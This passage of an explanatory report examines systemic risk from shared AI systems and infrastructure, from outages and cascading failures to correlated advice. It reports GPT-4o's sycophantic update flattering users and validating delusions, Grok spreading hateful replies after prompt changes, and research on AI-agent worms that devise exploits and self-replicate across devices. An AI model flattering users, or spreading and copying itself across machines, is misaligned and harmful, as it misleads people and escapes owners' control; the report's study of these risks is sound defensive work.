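| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A network that carries web traffic | Many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude | About three hours until most traffic returned | Loss of service |
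| Moltbook, early 2026 | A database | 1.5 million agent tokens exposed | Closed within hours of Wiz's warning | Exposed data, with a risk of corrupted behaviour |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A software library | Computers that installed either altered version | Blocked within hours | Exposed data |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A network gateway | Over 80% of the gateway's servers | Under two hours to spread, nearly a day or more to repair | Loss of service |

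### Three disruptions in five days

The day after Microsoft's servers failed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The following Monday, 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble making payments. Some people suspected a common cause, perhaps an AI system. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin encouraged the idea by telling Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed "superintelligence" could be responsible. But Mullin also described the incidents as unrelated and was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks.

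The FAA's network problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, during work on a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Equipment there and at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, flooded the FAA's communications network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network stabilised after technicians blocked the two sites and turned off broadcasting on the routers where the flood had begun. They also turned it off on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

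The FAA, its contractor and the Transportation Secretary still disagree about who was at fault. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had forced through an installation while a fault in a fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy thinks the router is sound but L3Harris configured it incorrectly. He has asked for an official investigation. In all three accounts, the trouble started inside the FAA's own network, and none involves Microsoft.

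JPMorgan attributed its transaction problems to a software bug in hardware on its own premises. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*, JPMorgan said other banks had slow transactions only when dealing with JPMorgan. Customers of those banks noticed the problem too, which could make it look like a wider failure. Zelle, a payment service that many US banks share, was working normally, although payments through it could be slow if either bank involved was having trouble.

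In both the Microsoft and FAA failures, excess traffic overwhelmed equipment that had handled its traffic until then. But similar mechanisms can operate in unconnected systems, just as rust can cause two separate bridges to collapse.

Coincidences like this are also more common than they seem. If large outages happen at random and independently of each other, about twice a month on average, the chance that at least three fall within some period of five consecutive days in a year is about one in two. Establishing a common cause would take more specific evidence, such as the same faulty component in all three systems or proof that one failure set off the next.

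### Why dependent networks can collapse abruptly

When two networks depend on each other, failures in one can cause failures in the other, and vice versa. A power station may need a communications network to receive instructions, and the communications network needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) calculated how failures spread between two such networks, using the Italian blackout of 2003 as their motivating example.

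Their model has two networks of equal size, and every node in one depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner works too. When an attack or fault destroys some nodes in network A, their partners in network B fail. Those failures cut other nodes in B off from the largest group, so the partners of those nodes in A fail, which cuts off more nodes in A. The failures pass back and forth until the remaining nodes all work or none are left.

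If links join nodes at random, a short equation gives the result. Write p for the share of A's nodes that survive the first blow, k for the average number of links per node, and P for the share of all nodes that still work at the end. For a single network with no partner,

P = p (1 − e^(−kP))

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. A node therefore works if it survived the first blow and has such a link. With two dependent networks, its partner needs a link to the working group in the other network as well, so the same chance appears twice:

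**P = p (1 − e^(−kP))²**

Squaring that chance changes how the system fails. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP. In a single network, the right-hand side is then proportional to P, so even a very small working group can sustain itself, and the group can shrink gradually to nothing. In the pair, the right-hand side is then proportional to P², which is far smaller than P, so a small working group cannot survive. Once damage pushes the pair's working group below a certain size, the group collapses to zero.

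The table gives the results for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes destroyed at first | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

As the initial damage rises from 38% to 39%, the single network barely changes, while the dependent pair loses everything. When the initial damage destroys 39% of A, 54% of A still works after the first step, followed by 45% of B, 41% of A and 39% of B in the next steps. The losses shrink for many steps before they speed up again, so an operator might wrongly conclude that the worst is over.

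Hubs helped the single networks that Albert and colleagues studied to withstand random losses. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that in pairs of networks that depend on each other, a more unequal distribution of links makes random failures more dangerous. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links and is easily cut off, and when that node fails, the hub fails too.

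The model assumes complete dependence, but real organisations often have backup power, stored data or staff who can do a job by hand for a while. In later work with a similar model, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that the decline becomes gradual again when enough nodes can manage without a partner. The exact 39% threshold therefore has little meaning for any real pair of systems.

None of the incidents above was a collapse of this kind. Drift's customers depended on Drift, but Drift could run without any one of them. The gateway servers in the Microsoft outage brought each other down through redistributed traffic, but they were all in one network. The model would apply more closely to a cloud provider whose AI agents repair the same servers they run on. If enough servers fail, the agents stop as well, and recovery may need people or equipment outside both systems.

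### What financial authorities can and cannot see

Financial regulators have studied reliance on shared suppliers for years, because a bank that cannot process payments soon causes trouble for others. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole UK financial system, examined AI in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*. It warned that if many firms rely on a few providers for a service, a disruption at one of them could threaten that system, especially if firms cannot switch quickly.

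A survey published in late 2024 by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives some evidence of concentration. When financial firms named the outside providers they used for AI, the top three in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. These shares don't measure how much work each provider does or whether a bank could carry on without it. For example, a provider used by ten banks may count the same whether they use it to summarise meetings or to approve payments.

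In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, a report on how authorities track these risks. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this work. They lacked agreed definitions of AI and comparable data across firms, and had difficulty judging how critical a particular AI service was to the firm that used it.

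The most important gap may be in the layers behind a bank's direct suppliers. Suppose a bank buys fraud detection from one company and a customer-service agent from another. Its records list two suppliers, but both products may call the same model, and that model may run in the same cloud as the bank's own website. If a hundred banks have similar arrangements, a regulator who combines their supplier lists could find two hundred contracts with dozens of companies and still miss the one provider that all the banks rely on. To find it, the regulator would need each supplier to disclose which models, clouds and software libraries its products depend on, and to update that list whenever they change.

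Even a complete list would not show how banks would behave in an outage. Ten banks may each name the same second provider as a fallback, and that provider may not have the capacity to serve all ten at once. Microsoft's gateway failed in much the same way when each server passed its traffic to others that could not handle it.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests to show how firms would cope if a shared model or provider failed. These tests could reveal common dependencies before an outage does, but only if the scenarios cover more than the suppliers that banks already know about.

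## What happens to people who rely on the same AI system?

Suppose 10,000 shopkeepers decide how much stock to order before a holiday. If each asks a different accountant, some order too much and others too little, and their mistakes largely cancel out. If they all ask the same AI system and it overestimates demand, they all order too much. Even if the shopkeepers never contact each other, they are a linked population, because one model, hidden instruction or update shapes the advice they all get.

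The damage depends on how much weight people give to the advice. Suppose each shopkeeper's own estimate is typically off by 20%, independently and in either direction, while the system's estimate is 10% too high. The average of 10,000 independent estimates would typically be within about 0.2% of the truth. But if everyone moves halfway from their own estimate towards the system's, the average ends up about 5% too high, and adding more shopkeepers doesn't reduce that error. In general, if people move a fraction w of the way towards the system's estimate, the error in the group's average includes w times the system's error.

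### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on several measures, and it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

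OpenAI alone decided to release the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor safeguard because people who enjoy being agreed with are unlikely to report it as a fault.

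OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, but does not estimate how many received the GPT‑4o update or acted on the new version's advice. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

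OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got it back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April. The episode lasted about five days. Withdrawing the update for everyone could not undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice.

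The consequences could be worse if the users were officials. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) argues that an AI adviser that learns to seek approval could gradually degrade a government's decisions. This argument is conjecture, and the essay has no data on officials who used the update.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A company can also change what its chatbot tells everyone without retraining the model. Chatbots usually work from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation, often out of users' sight. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X mention it in a post.

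At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok's reply bot to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI acknowledged that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an earlier unapproved change in February on one employee.

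Grok's replies were public, so users and journalists quickly noticed them and shared screenshots. xAI did not say when it corrected the prompt, but 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the episode lasted a few hours. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

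Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Some of these told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about causing offence. As a result, hateful posts in a thread made hateful replies more likely, and Grok's replies then became part of the thread.

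xAI did not say who had written or approved the update. Its staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, despite the promise of round-the-clock monitoring. According to *Groks instructies*, a repost of xAI's full statement, the company switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., after about 16 hours. At least three of those hours came after staff had noticed. The same statement stresses that the language model itself had not changed and that other services using it were unaffected.

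The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the prompts it published, so the transparency promised in May would not have helped outsiders find the cause in July.

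There is no good count of how many people either change reached. Later in 2025, Grok had 64 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, provides the best evidence on replies on X. It counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62% of such posts over three months. At those rates, Grok would write about 420,000 replies in 16 hours, although use in July may have been lower. Half the replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, so Grok's influence on X came mainly from the number of separate conversations it joined.

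### What happened to human forecasts

These cases show that one change can alter what a great many people are told, but not how far people's own views moved. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such a shift on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The formula for the effective number of independent judges gives about 1.2 for three models with that correlation, slightly below the paper's figure of 1.3. Some of the answers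 may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out 154 suspect questions hardly changed the correlation.

Spiro concludes that the models work almost like a single oracle. But this way of measuring errors can produce a high correlation between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose half of all questions resolve as yes, and two people independently pick random probabilities between 30% and 70%. Both will be too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95, even though neither knows anything and they share no bias. The models' shared tendency to overestimate yes is better evidence of a common flaw.

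To test whether models influenced human forecasts, Spiro used 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023. Forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers. However, people and models can both approach the truth without influencing each other, so Spiro separated movement towards the models from movement towards the actual outcome.

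The remaining effect, an estimate of w, was 0.023. When the models' average was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community moved only about an extra 0.2 points towards it. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it, but the paper's error estimates imply about 1,300.

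The upper end of the interval makes it unlikely that these forecasters closed much more than 7% of the gap. But ChatGPT had been out for only two months at the second measurement, and the three models used to calculate the gap did not yet exist. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. On the Brier score, which averages the squared errors and is 0 for a perfect forecaster, the community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. People who have less experience, or no better source to compare a model with, may rely on it much more.

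Spiro also compared humans' and models' average errors in five subject areas. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases already present in human writing. That is plausible, but five averages provide little evidence for it. Excluding technology questions, of which only 16 were from the earlier period, lowers the first correlation to about 0.55. Chance could also easily have produced the difference between the two periods.

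### People who absorbed an AI system's bias

Controlled experiments have found much stronger effects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on the whole. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time.

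New participants then gave their own answers, saw the algorithm's, and could change theirs. They did so in about a third of the cases where the algorithm disagreed. Over time, their own answers also became more biased, rising from about 50% "sad" to about 56%, roughly two-fifths of the way to the algorithm's rate. The effect was stronger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them.

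This supports Spiro's suggestion that AI can pick up a human bias and return it stronger. But the faces appeared only briefly and the right answer was hard to judge, so participants had good reason to defer to the AI. Metaculus forecasters could take weeks, look for evidence and build on a record of past successes. The two results are compatible if w is small for experienced people with good information and much larger for people making quick, uncertain judgements.

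A hidden instruction can have a similar effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The survey came soon after the writing, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

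### Whether a quarter of a group is enough

People who follow an AI system's advice may influence others who never use it. Centola, Becker and colleagues studied how a minority can change a group's behaviour in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people played the naming game, in which partners earned money by giving the same name to a person in a photograph. Each group soon settled on one name.

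Committed minorities in favour of a different name then joined the groups. When the minority made up less than about 25% of a group, hardly anyone else adopted its choice. At about 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the group ended up using the new name.

If a quarter of a community always followed an AI system's advice, the rest might follow in a similar way, but users are rarely that committed. ChatGPT's users complained about its flattery within days, and even in the experiment with faces, people kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements. Suppose 40% of a group uses a system and each user follows it two-thirds of the time. On average, about 27% of the group is following it at any moment, but these people are not a committed minority, because each of them is open to persuasion.

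The task also matters. Any name for a face is as good as another, so people's only reason to choose one is that others have chosen it. Choosing a slang word or a messaging app is similar. Deciding whether a medicine is safe is different, because people have reasons to resist a false answer. Centola and colleagues expect the tipping point to vary between settings, and in simulated populations of AI agents it ranged from almost no one to nearly everyone.

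The experiment also depended on contact between members, whereas a shared adviser can influence people who never meet. If a system directly persuades 60% of a population, a majority forms without a tipping point. Centola and colleagues' result applies afterwards, when those people meet everyone else.

### Brains joined directly

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into signals for a machine, and some interfaces also send signals into the brain. In principle, such devices could link people much more closely than a shared adviser does. So far, researchers have demonstrated only very simple links.

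In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues connected people in groups of three to play a game similar to Tetris. Two people in each group could see the whole screen and decided whether to turn a falling block. Sensors on their heads picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse passed it to the third person's brain, where it produced a flash of light for one answer and no flash for the other. The third person, who could not see where the block had to fit, then made the final choice. The five groups were right about 81% of the time.

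The researchers also made one sender's signals unreliable. The receivers learned which sender to trust, so a direct signal to the brain did not force them to accept a false message. But each message was only a yes or a no, and the receivers knew it came from someone else. No one knows whether people could distrust a richer signal that felt like a thought of their own.

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* considers a much closer union, in which technology binds people into a collective mind. They argue that this might plausibly happen, and that such a society could be desirable and allow a new form of flourishing. They also think people should stay open to forms of value that do not depend on individuality. This is a philosophical argument about a society that does not exist, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

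In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) argue more cautiously that existing theories of collective agency and responsibility do not adequately describe people whose thinking is linked by technology. If a planted error led such a group to cause harm, for example, it might be unclear whether to blame the member who first had the idea, those who acted on it or the whole group. Members of a closely joined group might also lose the independent judgement they need to question one another, but that is also conjecture.

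Security researchers have demonstrated more limited attacks, which expose private data or corrupt a device's output but don't implant beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic and colleagues used a consumer headset to record people's brain responses to images related to private facts, such as their bank. The recordings reduced uncertainty about those facts by roughly 15 to 40% compared with random guessing. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2021), Zhang, Wu and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice in a recorded brain signal could make a spelling device produce whatever text an attacker chose.

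In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Schroder and colleagues use a hypothetical threat model to examine implants that connect to a network, and conclude that remote attacks are a greater risk than physical ones. They want manufacturers to be able to update implants without surgery to fix security flaws, and to strictly control who can change the software. A manufacturer that could update thousands of implants remotely would be a hub like CrowdStrike, and one faulty update could affect every patient who received it.

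## Does diversity stop an attack from spreading?

Using several different products reduces the risk that they will all fail together, as copies of one product can. Farmers and security researchers recommended this kind of diversity long before AI agents existed. It works best against an attack that stays the same as it spreads, but AI now allows an attack to change with each target.

### Rice fields and Windows computers

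In September 2003, seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. They were mainly concerned about viruses and worms. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. The report's introduction, which Mandl (2003) posted to a mailing list, points out that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so most were vulnerable to the same worms at the same time. According to the digital rights group EDRi, the report compared this with monoculture in farming and called on governments to intervene. Geer says in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably already used "monoculture" in this sense in 1997.

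In farming, there is strong evidence that diversity limits disease. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, worked with farmers in Yunnan, China, to control rice blast, a fungal disease. The farmers planted single rows of sticky rice, which catches blast easily, between groups of four rows of more resistant hybrid rice. The trial covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in 1999. Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixed fields than in single-variety plots, and their yield was 89% higher. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped spraying against the disease.

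Software may not benefit from diversity as much as rice did. The hybrid rice was resistant and could act as a barrier, but two operating systems may be equally vulnerable. The sticky rice also stood taller than the hybrid, which gave it drier, sunnier conditions that suit the fungus less. Computer networks have no equivalent of this effect.

A company can add diversity without making a second product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to scramble code in Windows Vista so that worms would spread less easily. The general technique places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in each computer's memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed location fails on most machines. It is cheap because the company still maintains only one product, but it helps only against attacks that depend on the memory layout. It would not stop a planted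 instruction from misleading copies of an AI model, because the instruction would work wherever the copies were stored in memory.

### How many types are enough

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when mixing should work. Suppose a population contains m equally common types of agent, and agents meet at random. If all agents were of one type, each compromised agent would compromise R others. Write c for the chance that an attack that succeeds against one type also succeeds against another. (In the model of random paired chat, c had a different meaning, the share of agents compromised.)

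On average, 1/m of the agents that a compromised agent could reach are of its own type, and the attack works on all of them. The remaining (m − 1)/m are of other types, and the attack works on a fraction c of those. Adding the two groups gives the new reproduction number:

**R × (1 + (m − 1)c) / m**

The table starts from an R of 2.1, the highest early value in the experiment with shared files.

| Number of types | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.5 |
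|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.05 |

Three types are enough to stop an attack that cannot cross between them. If c is 0.4, stopping the attack takes eight types. If c is 0.5, three types only reduce R to 1.4, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.05, so the attack still spreads. Diversity alone can stop an attack only if c is below 1/R, where R is the value with a single type. In the full mesh of 101 agents, where R was 25, c would have to be below 0.04, and stopping even an attack that never crossed between types would take 26 types.

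The result also depends on the types being equally common. If an attack cannot cross between types but one type makes up 60% of the population, R within that type is 1.26, so the attack can spread through it.

Diversity also gives less protection when contact is not random. If each company gives all its staff the same assistant, and people mostly exchange files with colleagues, an attack will keep reaching assistants of the same type, however many products are on the market. The Yunnan farmers avoided this problem by alternating varieties within each field. For an attack on a shared model or software library, all the products that use it count as one type.

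### Separate teams, shared mistakes

The value of c depends on whether different products have different weaknesses. Engineers once hoped to ensure this by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

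Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and that in other cases different mistakes caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

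Diversity still helped considerably. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

AI models from different developers also share many errors, with a correlation of about 0.4 in the prediction-market study. Both results concern accidental mistakes, and an attacker can do more damage by exploiting the same overlap. In Knight and Leveson's test, only about one input in 800 made several versions fail. Such an input would seldom come up in ordinary use, but an attacker could search for one and use it repeatedly.

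### Agents that run different models

Few experiments have let an attack spread through a population of agents that run different models. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did so while testing a cure that spreads between agents the same way the attack does. The experiment used the random paired chat from *Agent Smith* and gave each agent one of two image-reading models, LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, and one of two programs that help choose an image from the agent's album. The attack performed worse in this mixed population. But the paper shows the result only as a curve, without stating the size of the difference, and does not separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing the programs.

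In *Agent Smith*, an image prepared against two models spread through a mixed population of both. Preparing one image that works on several models may be harder, but if an attacker succeeds, c is close to 1 even though the population is mixed.

A mixture can also include a model that resists the attack altogether. In the study of beliefs that spread through conversation, some models were immune to a belief that others adopted. Such a model could slow the spread, as the rows of hybrid rice did. If a compromised agent would otherwise convert 2.1 others on average (R = 2.1) and 60% of those are immune, it converts only 0.84.

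Having everyone use the immune model would be the best defence against that particular belief, but it would make the population a monoculture again. An attacker who found a weakness in that one model could then reach everybody. A mixture of models is insurance, because nobody knows which model the next attack will fit.

### A worm that plans each attack separately

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can enter only machines with a matching flaw, and patching those flaws stops it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built without this limitation. It contains an AI agent that looks for a weakness in each machine and devises an attack to exploit it. The agent runs on a freely downloadable model from 2025 that needs only one graphics processor, and the worm can use processors in the machines it takes over.

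The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers. These ran several versions of Linux and Windows and represented servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. The researchers released the worm from a single machine, let it run for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

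| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 computers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained an administrator's level of control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper says the worm successfully attacked 73.8% of the network, and press reports repeated this figure. The figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found, rather than by all 33 computers.

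The worm's attempts to gain control succeeded 63 to 72% of the time for the two kinds of weakness it handled best, and 34 to 49% for the other three, which included weaknesses in web applications and Windows. Most failures came from errors in the code it wrote. Other copies could then try again, so surviving one attempt did not make a computer safe. Across all attempts, 44% succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 82%. But some computers were much harder to take over than others, and after a week the worm had still not gained full control of about ten of the 33.

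The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers added three computers with such flaws and gave the worm access to their public descriptions. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

For an attack like this, c is the chance that the worm can find a way into an unfamiliar type of machine, not the chance that one fixed attack works on both types. The experiment suggests that c can be well above one half, at least when every machine has a weakness.

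That condition made the worm's task much easier. The network also had no antivirus software, active firewalls or other defences, and every computer could reach every other. Guan and colleagues ran the worm's model on a shared pool of processors during the main tests, so the worm may have spread faster than it would on stolen hardware alone. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The mixture of systems did not stop the worm, but the study had no uniform network for comparison, so it does not show how much the mixture slowed the worm down.

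The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, whereas a worm with ready-made attacks can repeat them. Diversity may therefore still slow an attack, because an adaptive worm has to work out how to enter each kind of system. Guan and colleagues expect this delay to shrink as models and hardware improve. Whether the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose each compromised computer takes over another every two days on average. If defenders clean it after one day, it takes over an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5), and the worm dies out. If nobody notices for ten days, R is 5.

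Security practitioners doubt that the worm would do as well in a real company. Trevor Horwitz, security chief of TrustNet, says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real networks have inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that make spread harder than in a laboratory. But Mike Wilkes, his counterpart at Aikido Security, notes that large companies also tend to have neglected systems and unmanaged devices, where known flaws and weak passwords persist. Both may be right, because an untidy network is harder for a worm to predict but also harder for its owners to secure.

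### Television boxes and other household devices

Diversity may not stop a worm from spreading across connected household devices, which come from many manufacturers and contain many kinds of hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across such devices. They tested parts of the process separately.

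The researchers first tested whether cheap devices could run a model at all. They linked 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a model's work among them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

A second test dealt more directly with diversity. A small model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Mac computers. It succeeded on eight, so unfamiliar hardware was not much of an obstacle, although this test did not require the model to break into anything.

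For the third test, the researchers simulated eight Android devices without password protection in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, directed the spread, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. No small model copied itself across household hardware, and this test did not include the real television boxes. The eight simulated devices also ran the same version of Android, so the trials provide little evidence about whether such a worm could spread between different systems.

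Another result from the study suggests that diversity may delay a worm less as it spreads. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that in one test, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation of copies to as much as 84% in later ones, which inherited notes from earlier attempts. If copies share what they learn, only the first to meet an unfamiliar device has to start from nothing. The Toronto worm's copies also shared the passwords they found.

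Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a worm built on such a model might take days to double in number. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) notes that their estimate of its speed and reach is rough, because it rests on one type of device and one earlier botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, but most were off-brand Android television boxes, so it is poor evidence of how a worm would fare among more varied devices. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the news agency AFP that the findings were unsurprising but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI to improve their own attacks are a bigger threat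 at present.

AI may also weaken the protection that rare systems get from being unprofitable to attack. A human expert who spends a week breaking into an unusual device gains little if few people own one, so attackers tend to concentrate on common products or valuable targets. In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), Anthropic suggests that small agents may be much more likely than human attackers to make that effort. Guan and colleagues also note that their worm runs on stolen computing power, so each additional victim costs the attacker nothing.

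### More products to secure

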